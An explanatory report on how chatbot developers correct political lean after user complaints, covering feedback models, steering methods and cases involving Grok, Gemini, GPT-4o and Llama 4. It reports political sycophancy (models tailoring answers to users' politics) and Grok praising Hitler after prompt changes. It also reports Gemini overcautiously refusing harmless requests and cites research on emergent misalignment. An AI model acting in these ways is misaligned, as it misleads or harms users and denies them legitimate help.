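People who work in politics seem more divided by party in which chatbots they use. AAPC's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting* (2026), a survey of 213 American political consultants, found that 25% of Republicans used Grok, compared with only 5% of Democrats. Another survey of campaign professionals, by the newsletter Anchor Change and its partners, found 18 Grok users, including 14 Republicans and one Democrat. In both surveys, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to use Claude. But ChatGPT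 was more popular with Democrats in the first survey and much more popular with Republicans in the second. The second had only 68 respondents, according to Campaigns & Elections' *A New Survey Reveals How Campaign Pros Are Actually Using AI*, so the first is somewhat better evidence.

Party differences may also have little to do with politics. The economists Bloom and Makridis found that a gap between the parties in AI use at work disappeared when they accounted for education, industry and occupation.

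Newspapers give some idea of what could happen if users did sort themselves. In *What Drives Media Slant?* (2010), Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro measured the slant of more than 400 American daily newspapers by counting phrases that one party's members of Congress used more than the other's, such as "death tax" among Republicans and "estate tax" among Democrats. Readers preferred papers that shared their politics, and papers' slant tended to match the politics of the local market. Readers' politics accounted for about a fifth of the variation in slant, and the owner's identity for far less.

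A chatbot competes for users everywhere, so its political lean can affect who uses it, and those users' complaints can then affect its lean. A city newspaper's market stays much the same whatever it prints, because its possible readers are mostly the people who live nearby.

Suppose left-wing and right-wing users each start with a total readiness to complain of 1,000, so the balance point is 0. A rival chatbot then draws away a fifth of the remaining right-wing users each round, and the right-wing total falls to 800, 640, 512 and 410. If the developer corrects the model to the balance point each time, its lean moves left from 0 to −0.11, −0.22, −0.32 and −0.42. If the rival drew away left-wing users instead, the model would move right by the same amounts.

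The lean never reverses, because each correction is a reasonable response to the users who remain. Total complaints fall from 2,000 to about 1,160 over the four rounds, while the model moves towards what only one side wants.

The balance point can drift even without a rival that favours one side. Suppose there are 1,000 left-wing users and 1,100 right-wing users, all equally ready to complain, and each round a fifth of each group leaves for each point of distance between the model and what that group wants. The balance point starts at about +0.05, where both sides complain equally and about 210 users leave from each. Those 210 are a larger share of the smaller group, so the balance point moves further right. After ten rounds it is at +0.41.

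New users could prevent this. If 200 people joined from each side every round, the balance point would stay close to +0.05. But if the newcomers came because of the chatbot's political reputation, they would add to the drift. So the developer needs to know who is joining as well as who is leaving.

It is still uncertain whether users who are dissatisfied with a model's politics actually stop using it. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, people whose chatbot covertly argued with them said they were slightly less inclined to keep using it. But they sent about as many messages as the other participants over the eight weeks, perhaps partly because the researchers were paying them to.

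### Users who notice at different speeds

Even among people who stay and keep the same politics, some notice an update immediately and others months later. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2022) extends the theory of performative prediction to populations like this, whose behaviour depends on their own past as well as on the current model. In one version, one group reacts to the current model, a second to the previous one, and so on. In another, the whole population responds gradually, so each round's data mix the old data with the response to the new model.

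Memory can prevent retraining from settling. In one of the paper's examples, the next outcome is

1 + ε × last outcome + ε × current prediction

where ε measures how strongly each influences the result. The developer always sets its prediction to the latest outcome. Each change in the prediction is then 2ε times the one before, so retraining converges only if ε is below 0.5. Without the memory term, it would converge for any ε below 1. At 0.6, memory turns changes that shrink by 40% a round into changes that grow by 20%.

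A gradual response is less dangerous in that example, where a high prediction leads to a higher outcome, than it is with complaints, which push the model back. Suppose users' impression of a chatbot moves halfway towards its current lean in each round, and they complain about that impression. With a target of 0 and a gain of 0.8, a model that has long been at −10 goes to −2, +2.8, +4.1, +3.1, +1.4 and −0.1. The lean overshoots, but the swings die out at any gain below 2 because users' impressions are up to date enough to restrain the developer. With a delay of one full round, the gain would have to be below 1.

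Brown and colleagues also compared retraining every round with waiting until every group had adjusted to the current model. Both methods converge when people react weakly enough to the model. In a simulation of loan applicants in three groups, retraining every round reached a stable model in less time, while waiting usually took fewer retrainings. The simulated lender fits a fresh model to the data each time, so it can't add the same correction twice when a group is slow to react. A developer that adjusts its current model in response to complaints could repeat a correction this way, so it has more reason to wait.

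In the simulation, the fastest group received slightly more favourable decisions than the slowest during the first ten rounds, but the difference disappeared once everyone had caught up. By analogy, if one political side notices a chatbot's updates sooner, the effect on the chatbot's lean should be temporary, unless the developer acts before the other side has noticed.

Suppose each side sends 1,000 complaints per round when the model is at the target of 0, and the developer moves the model there from −0.5. Right-wing users follow the company's announcements and respond at once, so their complaints of "too far left" fall from 1,500 to 1,000. Left-wing users haven't noticed the change yet and still send 500 complaints, as they did about the old version. The model is on target, but the developer sees twice as many complaints from the right as from the left, which looks like a reason to move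 it further right. If the developer left the model alone for one more round, it would receive 1,000 complaints from each side.

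## How does a model respond when its lean is pushed?

The calculations so far assume that the developer can choose how far to move the model. In practice, a developer chooses an instruction or a set of training examples and finds out afterwards how far the model moved. An instruction that barely moves one model can move another a long way across the scale, and a change meant for one subject often alters the answers on others.

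### Why the gain is hard to know in advance

A model's response can depend on the direction of the push. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) gave seven openly available models the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire of 62 statements with an economic left–right scale and a social libertarian–authoritarian scale. The models answered as 200,000 invented people, first from a plain description of each person and then with the label "right-authoritarian" or "left-libertarian" added.

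The right-wing label moved Llama-3.1-70B 4.7 points to the right on the economic scale, while the left-wing label moved it only 1.0 point to the left. Most of the models started left of centre, so they may have had less room to move further left. Three of the four smallest models moved right on economics under the left-wing label. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B, moved 2.8 points to the right under the left-wing label and 1.6 under the right-wing one.

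These models were role-playing, and a chatbot's ordinary answers might shift differently. But if a model behaved like Llama-3.1-70B, and its developer chose the strength of instructions based on how the model responded to leftward corrections, the first rightward correction would move the model more than four times as far as intended.

Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026), in *Political Plasticity*, tried system prompts that named a political side or listed its positions on nine subjects, such as vaccines and gun control, but most models hardly changed their yes-or-no answers. Slanted example answers in the user's message shifted the models' answers much more, and the shift grew as the number of examples rose from one to nine. But when the researchers reversed the test questions so that "yes" became the conservative answer, most models moved opposite to the intended direction. Some of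 the apparent political movement may have been a change in how readily the models said yes.

The two studies disagree about Llama-3.3-70B. A single label moved it 5.2 points to the right on economics in Bernardelle's test, but nine examples barely moved it in Bianchi's, at least in English. Both results could be right, since Bernardelle's team asked the model to play a character and Bianchi's showed it sample answers. A developer therefore can't use someone else's experiment to estimate its own gain (how far the model moves for a given correction).

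The gain also varies between issues. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) asked nine models 24 disputed questions, mostly about international politics. They then tried to change the answers with opposing arguments, arguments for both sides, reversed questions and other languages. In 118 of the 216 combinations of model and issue, none of these changed the model's side. Mistral-7B changed sides on 19 of the 24 issues and Grok-3-mini on five. A developer that pushes every issue at once may therefore move the loosely held positions a long way and leave the others unchanged.

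A correction that works in English may also fail in other languages. On seven disputes between countries with different languages, the models switched sides in 36.7% of cases when the language of the question changed. In the dispute over the Aegean islands, GPT-4o-mini backed Greece when asked in Greek and Turkey when asked in Turkish.

### Four ways to push a model

A system prompt is the quickest way to correct a model's lean, but it can reduce one fault while making another worse. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, tested Anthropic's published even-handedness instructions for Claude. With these instructions, Claude's tone toward the two political sides became more equal, but its answers became less helpful at roughly the same rate.

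A developer with access to a model's inner workings can instead use "activation steering", which adjusts the model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. The developer records the activations for liberal and conservative texts, takes the average difference between them, and adds some multiple of that difference whenever the model answers. The developer can adjust the strength of the push by changing the multiple, without retraining the model.

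In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) shifted the political lean of Llama-3.1-8B by changing a quarter of its attention heads, the components that relate different parts of a text to each other. They shifted it in either direction in English, and the adjustment they derived from English texts also worked in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French.

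The side effects were much worse in some of those languages. In Turkish, steering towards liberal answers raised the number of unusable answers on the 62-statement test from fewer than one to about 33. Steering towards conservative answers caused almost none in Turkish but about 26 in Romanian. The same settings produced fewer than two in English, so a developer that tested only in English would have missed the problem.

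*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), a study of 50 behaviours also titled *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found that pushing a model harder strengthens the intended trait up to a point and then weakens it. Beyond that point, a developer that responded to continuing complaints by pushing harder would get less of the trait it wanted.

Other behaviours also change. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the rest, and found widespread and often lopsided effects. For example, strengthening one behaviour might amplify a second, while strengthening the second suppressed the first. The researchers could forecast many of these effects before steering. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) compared methods on two models and found that no activation method had a stronger effect than ordinary prompting without causing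 more overall damage.

The two remaining methods change the model itself. Fine-tuning can have a strong effect with only a few dozen chosen examples. Changing the reward model takes longer because the developer has to retrain it and then use it to retrain the chatbot. This also affects every answer the reward model scores, including answers on subjects nobody complained about.

| Method | Speed | Strength | How to undo it | Main side effects |
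|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Hours | Varies greatly; weak in many models | Remove the instruction | Less helpful answers |
| Adjusted activations | Quick, once the developer has found the right direction | Adjustable, but falls off if pushed too far | Set the adjustment to zero | Unusable answers and changes in other behaviour |
| Fine-tuning on examples | Usually weeks, with testing | Strong | Restore the earlier version and lose its other improvements | Shifts on subjects missing from the examples |
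| Changed reward model | Slowest of the four | Potentially strong and broad | Restore both the chatbot and the reward model | Passes on unintended preferences, such as a preference for agreement |

In the case in the last row, if a developer restores the old chatbot but keeps the new reward model, the next round of training will bring the unwanted lean back.

### How a correction spreads to other subjects

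Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with either right-leaning or left-leaning answers. The answers were dry and factually defensible, and none mentioned a party or politician. An AI grader then scored the model's answers on other subjects, such as criminal justice and the environment, on a left–right scale with a range of one point. Training on the right-leaning answers moved the scores 0.19 to the right on average, and training on the left-leaning answers moved them 0.17 to the left.

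Data that doesn't seem political had similar effects. Fifty examples of workplace advice that emphasized diversity and inclusion moved the model 0.15 to the left across unrelated subjects. The researchers also wrote a balanced set of economics answers, and training on it moved the model to the right. Balanced data can evidently shift a model that already leans one way.

Three other AI graders, two of them from other companies, gave nearly identical results, and a multiple-choice test that needed no grader showed the same pattern. The effect was smaller in Gemma-3 12B, at 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary training data reduced the shifts unevenly. The left-trained model kept about half of its shift, while the right-trained model kept a clear shift in only two of ten subject areas. Such a precaution would therefore change a developer's gain by different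 amounts in the two directions.

The model also became more extreme in both directions after the right-leaning economics training, which the left–right scale did not show. Graham and colleagues wrote one set of questions to draw out extreme right-wing views and another to draw out extreme left-wing views. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's extremity score rose from 0.09 to 0.28 on the first set and from 0.11 to 0.31 on the second. A developer who looked only at the average lean could overlook this change.

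Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, looked for the cause inside four smaller models. They fine-tuned each model to the left and to the right on six subjects, one at a time, and compared the activations. Some neurons, the model's basic computing units, changed whichever subject the training covered, while others changed for only one. Copying the activity of the general neurons from a right-trained model into the original moved its answers right on all the subjects. Copying the activity of the subject-specific neurons mainly moved the answers on that subject.

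This suggests that freezing the general neurons during training could reduce spillover. In Llama-3.1-8B, it lowered the average spillover score from 0.63 to 0.42. The score fell by about half when the model was trained on crime but very little when it was trained on science, so a developer still couldn't correct one subject and assume that the others hadn't changed.

Similar spillovers occur outside politics. In "emergent misalignment", training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated tasks. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that the effect largely disappears when the same code is presented as material for a security course. The effect therefore seems to depend on what the examples imply about the kind of person answering, as well as on what they say. The same study traced the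 misalignment to a pattern of activations already present before fine-tuning. Blocking that pattern throughout training cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero.

If political training works the same way, training a model on right-leaning answers about tax may teach it to answer everything as a conservative would. This is plausible but far from established. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the cause of these broad effects as contested, and notes that their measured size depends on the grader and the threshold for counting an answer as bad. Political spillover also doesn't always follow party lines. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), training one model to support coastal American teams and another to support southern ones made their answers to nine political questions less certain, but didn't push the two models in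 opposite directions.

A developer may be able to predict some of the effects of fine-tuning in advance. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used the model's activations before fine-tuning to partly predict which answers would go wrong. Graham and colleagues found an easier method, which is to put five of the training examples in the prompt and see what changes. On economics, this reproduced most of the effect of fine-tuning. On other subjects, it often showed the direction of the shift but understated its size, and it sometimes missed a shift altogether.

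Fine-tuning with no political aim can also move different attitudes in different directions. *Amazing, They All Lean Left* (Neuman, Coleman and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama-3.1-8B before and after Meta fine-tuned it as an assistant, using 12 scales of political attitudes. The assistant scored further left by an average of 11% of each scale's range, but it moved right on four scales and didn't move on one. Most of the average shift came from a single scale on sexism, where the original model had strongly agreed with every statement. Without that scale, the average shift would have been about 3%.

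### When the average settles but the subjects don't

Suppose a chatbot's lean is −8 on tax and 0 on crime, so its average is −4. The developer wants 0 on both but watches only the average. It fine-tunes the model on right-leaning examples, which move tax three points to the right and crime five. The model is now at −5 on tax and +5 on crime, so the average is 0. The tax answers have improved, but the crime answers are now five points too far right, and the gap between the two subjects has grown from eight points to ten.

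Complaints may not reveal this, because conservatives' objections to the answers on tax could match progressives' objections to those on crime.

The gap between the subjects can keep growing if they respond differently to pushes in the two directions. Suppose a speech about crime produces a burst of complaints from progressives, and the developer pushes left. This time tax moves five points to −10 and crime moves three points to +2. The average is back at −4, so the developer repeats its original push to the right, which moves tax to −7 and crime to +7. The average has returned to 0, but the gap has grown from its original 8 points to 14. Each further pair of corrections would add another four points.

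These numbers are invented, but a model's answers can move unevenly. Some of Grok's answers moved left while others moved right. A developer can avoid the problem by measuring each subject separately and checking all of them after every correction.

### Agreeing with everyone

A model can also reduce complaints by telling each user what they want to hear. This is political sycophancy, which means shifting an answer towards the user's stated or apparent politics, a definition close to the one in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026). It occurs when two people ask the same question, expecting the same information, and get different answers because of their politics. Writing a conservative speech for someone who asks for one doesn't count.

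Training on user reactions encourages a model to agree with the user. Suppose an even-handed answer gets a thumbs-up from half of users on each side, and an answer that agrees with the user gets one from 90%. Training that rewards approval will favour agreement, even if nobody at the company wants it. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) cites earlier evidence that training on human preferences can make models agree with users more, and that larger models are more likely to do so on political questions. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) describes an experiment in which Törnberg and Schimmel randomly varied the political identity given in the prompt. The models' liberal lean shrank when the user appeared to be conservative.

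In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), researchers asked models to infer people's political views from their past conversations, and those people tended to rate the inferences as somewhat or very accurate. A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations could therefore adapt to a user's politics even if the user had never mentioned a party.

In the earlier example, one group of users wants a lean of −1 and the other wants +1, and each group has a total readiness to complain of 1,000. A model at +0.5 would normally receive 1,500 complaints of "too far right" and 500 of "too far left". If it moves each answer 80% of the way towards what the user wants, the left-wing users see a lean of −0.7 and the right-wing users see +0.9, so the complaints fall to 300 and 100. The model's default lean is still +0.5, and users whose politics it can't guess will get that lean.

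If the developer moves the model a fixed distance for each complaint, its gain has also fallen by 80%. The developer might notice that its corrections had become weak and respond five times as strongly. If it later removed the sycophancy, a gain of 0.5 would become 2.5, which is enough to produce growing swings.

Sycophancy can distort test results as well as complaint counts. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) argues that a model's answers to a political questionnaire depend partly on who it infers is asking. Even when researchers don't describe themselves, the answers may be tailored to the sort of person who gives chatbots political questionnaires.

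### Training for equal treatment

Consistency training, which Phan and colleagues introduced in May 2026, rewards a model for treating the two sides alike instead of moving it left or right by a chosen amount. Their opening example is a pair of requests to criticise Christianity and Islam. GPT-5.5 gave a sweeping criticism of Christianity but declined to make a blanket attack on Islam and offered a narrower criticism instead. Either answer might be defensible alone, but the unequal treatment shows only when someone compares them.

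The researchers score models on 50 pairs of opposing topics, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights. One score measures whether the two answers use similar framing and tone, and the other measures how fully the model helps. Neither score is enough alone, because a model could score well on tone by hedging every answer, or on helpfulness by writing slanted material for whoever asked.

The training has two parts. In the first, an AI model writes a left-leaning and a right-leaning reference answer on each topic. A grader then places the trained model's answer on a scale from 1 to 5 between them, and an answer at the midpoint gets the highest reward. The training multiplies this reward by a helpfulness score, so a balanced refusal gets no reward. The second part uses other political requests and rewards direct, substantial help with them.

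Phan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, on about 1,000 prompts. Its score for equal tone rose from 20.9% to 61.5%, and its helpfulness score rose from 51.6% to 95.1%. Grok 4.1 Fast, the best commercial model they tested, scored 47.4% and 87.6%. On a separate set of paired requests designed by Anthropic's researchers, the share that Qwen3-14B handled even-handedly rose from 82% to 98%.

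This approach avoids several of the problems above. A developer doesn't have to convert complaints into a distance, and a model at −5 on tax and +5 on crime would lose reward on both subjects instead of scoring a perfect average. The results are also strong for so little training data. But the score for tone comes from an AI grader using the same list of slanting techniques that guided the training, so it may overstate how well the method works. The helpfulness score averages individual answers without comparing the two sides, so the separate paired test is better evidence of equal treatment.

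Consistency training still takes its target from the reference answers. If the left-leaning reference is at −6 and the right-leaning one at +10, the midpoint is +2, and training will move the model toward +2 as if that were balanced. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the model would inherit any such asymmetry, and that the midpoint on an issue isn't necessarily the position most people would agree on. The midpoint may also be inaccurate, so a developer would have to keep factual questions out of this part of the training or check them separately.

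The topics come mainly from American and other Western politics, and each test covers a single exchange. The researchers note that their tests wouldn't detect whether a user who reveals a political opinion in passing might get less help many messages later. They suggest that similar training could reduce sycophancy, using one reference answer that flatters the user and another that contradicts the user, but they haven't tried it. They also didn't ask users on either side whether the trained model seemed fairer. Since partisans often see hostility in neutral news coverage, a more even-handed model could still receive many complaints.

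## What has happened when companies corrected a model after complaints?

Companies have several times changed chatbots after political complaints, but have seldom published measurements of a chatbot's lean before and after a change. Grok's changes are the best documented, because xAI released many of its system prompts and journalists later tested them in order.

A model's political lean oscillates when each correction provokes complaints that lead to the next correction, and the lean keeps crossing the value where it would settle. A single reversal, such as a company overcorrecting once and then restoring the old version, isn't enough to show oscillation. A model that moves in the same direction update after update is drifting.

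### Grok from February to July 2025

xAI launched Grok 3 in February 2025, and Musk promised that it would be more "based", slang for speaking freely whatever others think. Early testers found that it answered controversial questions much as its rivals did, according to Axios' *Musk's "based" Grok 3 takes the middle of the road* (2025). The essay *Grok Grok* described it as rather left-wing and extremely hostile to Trump and Musk.

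In the first known correction, an xAI employee told Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation, and the company removed the instruction after users noticed it. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) also describes an incident in May, when Grok began to mention a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa while answering questions about baseball and taxes. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt and promised to publish its prompts from then on.

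The July corrections began with complaints from the right. In June, a user objected to Grok's statement that right-wing political violence had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. Musk sided with the user and accused Grok of "parroting legacy media", although NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) says the statement was true. On June 21 he asked people on X for "politically incorrect" facts to use in training. The replies included a claim that COVID-19 vaccines had caused millions of unexplained deaths. Musk wanted to move Grok right by collecting examples for it to imitate, with no obvious limit on how far right those examples could be.

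On July 4 Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". That weekend, the company added instructions to the system prompt telling Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims it could substantiate. By July 8, users were making the opposite complaint, that Grok leaned right. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) gives the example of an answer that said electing more Democrats would be "detrimental" and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation.

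At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, xAI released another update, which it later said had mistakenly restored some outdated instructions. The update ran for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. During that time Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic remarks about Jewish surnames. On July 8 xAI removed the "politically incorrect" instruction and stopped Grok from posting text on X.

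The company released Grok 4 the next day, as planned. On July 11 it gave Grok new instructions to be more independent and to "not blindly trust" secondary sources such as the mainstream media. On July 15 it restored an earlier prompt that allowed "politically incorrect" answers. Accounts of the timing differ slightly, since The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports similar wording in the prompts xAI published around the time of its July 12 apology. xAI kept separate prompts for different versions of Grok, which may explain the difference.

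### Did the July correction overshoot?

If the weekend's instructions caused the antisemitic posts, xAI asked for a modest change in Grok's behaviour and got a much larger one. But the company blamed the accidental update, in an explanation reproduced by Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI. Staff tested the instructions separately and traced the behaviour to three of them, including one to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering and another not to fear offending "people who are politically correct". As a result, Grok tended to reinforce whatever users had already written, including hate speech.

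Outsiders can't fully check this. Willison pointed out that the line about offending people had never appeared in the prompts xAI published. The blogger thezvi, in *No, Grok, No*, doubted that the published wording alone could have had such an effect and suspected that xAI had also fine-tuned the model. But he noted that Grok reportedly behaved normally in private chats, which fits xAI's claim that the fault lay in how Grok handled posts on X.

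The posts probably resulted from an accident on top of a deliberate rightward correction, so they don't show how far the correction alone would have moved Grok. A left–right score would also describe the failure poorly, because many conservatives who wanted a less progressive chatbot would have found praise of Hitler as repellent as anyone else did.

Musk seemed to see it as a problem of balance. On July 12 he wrote that it was "surprisingly hard" to avoid both extremes, and that he had spent several hours trying to do so with the system prompt. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* also includes his explanation the next day that the internet contains a "vast mountain" of left-wing nonsense, a much smaller mountain of the right-wing kind and little in between. Ceron and colleagues did find more left-leaning than right-leaning documents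 in their study of training text, but most documents leaned neither way.

### What the New York Times measured

In *How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image* (2025), the New York Times tested how these changes affected Grok's answers. Reporters used Grok's developer interface to ask it 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago. They placed a system prompt that xAI had used on a particular date before the questions, then repeated the test with the next prompt. This let them recreate older versions of the chatbot, as The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* explains.

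By July 11, more than half of the answers (at least 21) had moved to the right, mostly on government and the economy. About a third (roughly 14) had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to a summary by the statistics site FlowingData. The movement was much less uniform than Musk's promises suggested, though the counts don't show how far each answer moved.

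heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* reports that Grok's answers became steadily more conservative from May, with one exception. The first update after the antisemitic posts moved them clearly to the left, and xAI reversed that shift within days. For example, the July 8 version gave the number of genders as "potentially infinite", while the July 11 version gave it as two and dismissed the earlier idea as "subjective fluff".

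Some answers also switched from one side to the other. With the May 16 prompt, Grok wouldn't say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, because it lacked "neutral statistics". In June it told a user on X that right-wing violence tended to be deadlier. With the July 6 prompt, it associated the left with more violent incidents.

The Times also tested the version of Grok that xAI sells to businesses, which doesn't have these political instructions. Its answers were much more neutral, similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini. xAI had therefore changed the public chatbot much more than the underlying model.

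This test isolates the effect of a system prompt well, because the questions stay the same while the instructions change. It doesn't capture the effects of fine-tuning, of the posts Grok read on X before replying, or of instructions xAI never published, such as the line it blamed for the events of July 8. Grok's replies to users that week may have been further right than any in the test.

Grok's answers moved right, left and right again in less than a week, a pattern better described as rightward drift with a brief rollback than as oscillation. xAI moved Grok left by withdrawing an instruction during a scandal over hate speech, not in response to progressives who thought it too conservative, and then went back to what it had been doing. Only complaints from Musk and people who agreed with him consistently led to action, so complaints from the other side had little chance to move Grok back.

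The speed of the corrections also varied widely. xAI took about three weeks to act on the June complaint about political violence. On another occasion, Grok named "misinformation and disinformation" as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, and Musk promised to "fix that by morning". WUSF (2025) reported that the new answer was low fertility, one of Musk's own concerns. Because xAI usually takes weeks but sometimes reacts overnight, an equation describing its corrections can't use a single value for gain or delay.

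### How Grok has changed since

Soon after Grok 4 came out, Promptfoo, a company that makes tools for testing AI systems, asked it and three rivals to agree or disagree with 2,500 political statements. An AI grader scored the answers from 0 for strongly right-wing to 1 for strongly left-wing. In Promptfoo's *Evaluating political bias in LLMs*, Grok 4 scored 0.655, slightly left of centre and close to Claude Opus 4 at 0.646. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 were further left, at 0.718 and 0.745.

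Grok's answers were unusually spread out, which its average did not show. About 68% were strongly left-wing or strongly right-wing, and only 2% were near the centre. For instance, it strongly supported a $15 minimum wage and strongly opposed public ownership of utilities. The test required every model to take a position without hedging, which probably exaggerated the spread. It also used Grok without X's system prompt, so the results reflect the underlying model more than the chatbot Musk had been correcting.

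A comparison a year later suggests that Grok moved to the right, although its average score would barely show the change. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* used scripted users who revealed their politics in small talk and then asked about abortion. The researcher tested Grok 3 in February 2026 and Grok 4.3 in July, scoring answers from 0 (strongly anti-abortion) to 10 (strongly in favour of legal abortion). Both versions often declined to take a position.

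When Grok 3 did take a side on abortion, it agreed with whoever was asking. On a scale where 5 is neutral and lower scores are more anti-abortion, its answers averaged 9.2 with strongly liberal users and 1.9 with moderately conservative ones. Grok 4.3 still agreed with conservatives, averaging 3.6 with moderate ones and 0.8 with strong ones, but its answers to strongly liberal users scored between 3.9 and 4.7, slightly on the anti-abortion side. If refusals count as 5, the overall average only moved from 5.10 to 4.72, so an auditor tracking that figure would have missed that Grok had stopped agreeing with strongly liberal users. The study covers only one issue across these two releases, and it can't show whether xAI intended the change.

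The pattern is similar for climate change. Scientific American's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points* quotes an expert who found misleading claims in about a tenth of Grok's answers and none in other major models' answers. By July 2026, in the scripted conversations, Grok 4.3 scored 9.6 out of 10 for agreement with the scientific consensus when it had no information about the user. With strongly sceptical users, the score fell to 6.8. Perhaps only some users were seeing the most contentious answers by then, which would leave fewer people able to complain about them.

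Phan and colleagues, whose consistency training appeared in the previous section, also scored older models on how equally they treat the two sides. On a combined measure of tone and helpfulness, where higher is better, Grok 3 scored 54.4%, Grok 4 50.5%, Grok 4.1 Fast 67.5%, Grok 4.2 60.1% and Grok 4.3 48.4%. Grok became more even-handed with 4.1 Fast, then lost the improvement by 4.3. A model can score badly by favouring either side, so these scores aren't evidence that Grok swung between left and right.

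xAI has also applied Grok to a much older complaint, that Wikipedia has a left-wing bias. Its AI-written encyclopedia, Grokipedia, is meant as an alternative. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) compared the two encyclopedias' biographies of American politicians by estimating, for each sentence, how likely its author was to support conservatives rather than liberals. Grokipedia's version was further right for 89% of 572 Republicans, by an average of 0.126 on a scale running from −1 to +1. For 590 Democrats the average shift was 0.001. Across all 98,013 biographies that the researchers could match, it was 0.002.

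Grokipedia's articles on Republicans read more as if supporters had written them, while those on Democrats hardly changed. Republicans in races where Musk's political action committee had spent heavily got no clear extra benefit, which suggests a general tendency rather than favours to particular candidates. Because the comparison is between two encyclopedias, it can't show how Grok changed over time. It does show that a correction can greatly affect how one party's politicians are described while barely moving the overall average.

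### Google's image generator

Google's Gemini is a clearer case of overshoot, although the complaints were about race in pictures rather than political answers. Critics had long objected that image generators mostly drew white people when asked for, say, a doctor. Google tuned Gemini to show a wider range of people. In February 2024, users posted its pictures of black and Asian soldiers in German uniforms from 1943, and of American founders who weren't white. Many conservatives accused Google of bias against white people.

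Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people on February 22, 2024, about three weeks after launching the feature. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better.* (2024), Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan explained that the company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Google began restoring images of people in late August, at first for paying users.

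People first complained that image generators left out minorities, and later that Gemini left out white people. The correction had gone from one fault to its opposite once. A second overcorrection might have started an oscillation, but Google switched the feature off and spent six months on a replacement. The America.gov chatbot's refusal to discuss the 2020 election had much the same effect, since a model that doesn't answer can't give an answer that leans too far either way. In both cases, users lost something useful.

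Google didn't publish a measurement of the fault before or after the correction. The viral pictures showed that Gemini could make absurd mistakes, but not how often it made them, or whether a typical request for a picture of a doctor or a teacher now produced a reasonable mix of people.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

User feedback helped make GPT-4o sycophantic in an update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. According to the company, the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data and several other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

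The users who had liked the update in testing and the people who were appalled by examples of its flattery online may both have been right about what they had seen. A flattering answer can please the user who gets it and look dangerous to someone else, particularly if the user has just said they plan to stop taking medication.

The complaints had no left–right direction, so OpenAI didn't need to decide how far to move the model and restored the previous version within days. A rollback is one of the few corrections whose result a developer can know in advance, because millions of people have already used the restored version. The old version's political lean presumably came back too. OpenAI's account includes no figures for political answers, so it is unclear whether the update had changed those answers.

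### Meta's attempt to reduce a left-wing lean

Meta's correction to Llama 4, also in April 2025, addressed a general political lean rather than a single scandal. In *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), the company said that all leading language models had historically leaned left on debated political and social topics, and attributed this to the text available on the internet. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) quotes the Llama team's aim of a model that can "articulate both sides of a contentious issue".

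Meta reported that Llama 4 refused fewer than 2% of requests on debated topics, compared with 7% for its predecessor, Llama 3.3. The company also said that Llama 4 gave answers with a strong political lean about half as often as Llama 3.3, at a rate similar to Grok's.

These figures suggest a substantial correction in a single release, but we can't tell from them whether Llama 4 crossed the centre, because Meta counted strongly political answers without separating left from right. Suppose Llama 3.3 had given 18 strongly left-wing answers and two strongly right-wing ones. If Llama 4 then gave one left-wing answer and nine right-wing ones, the total would have halved, but the model would lean the other way. There is no particular reason to think this happened, but separate totals would have shown whether it did.

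### ChatGPT across versions

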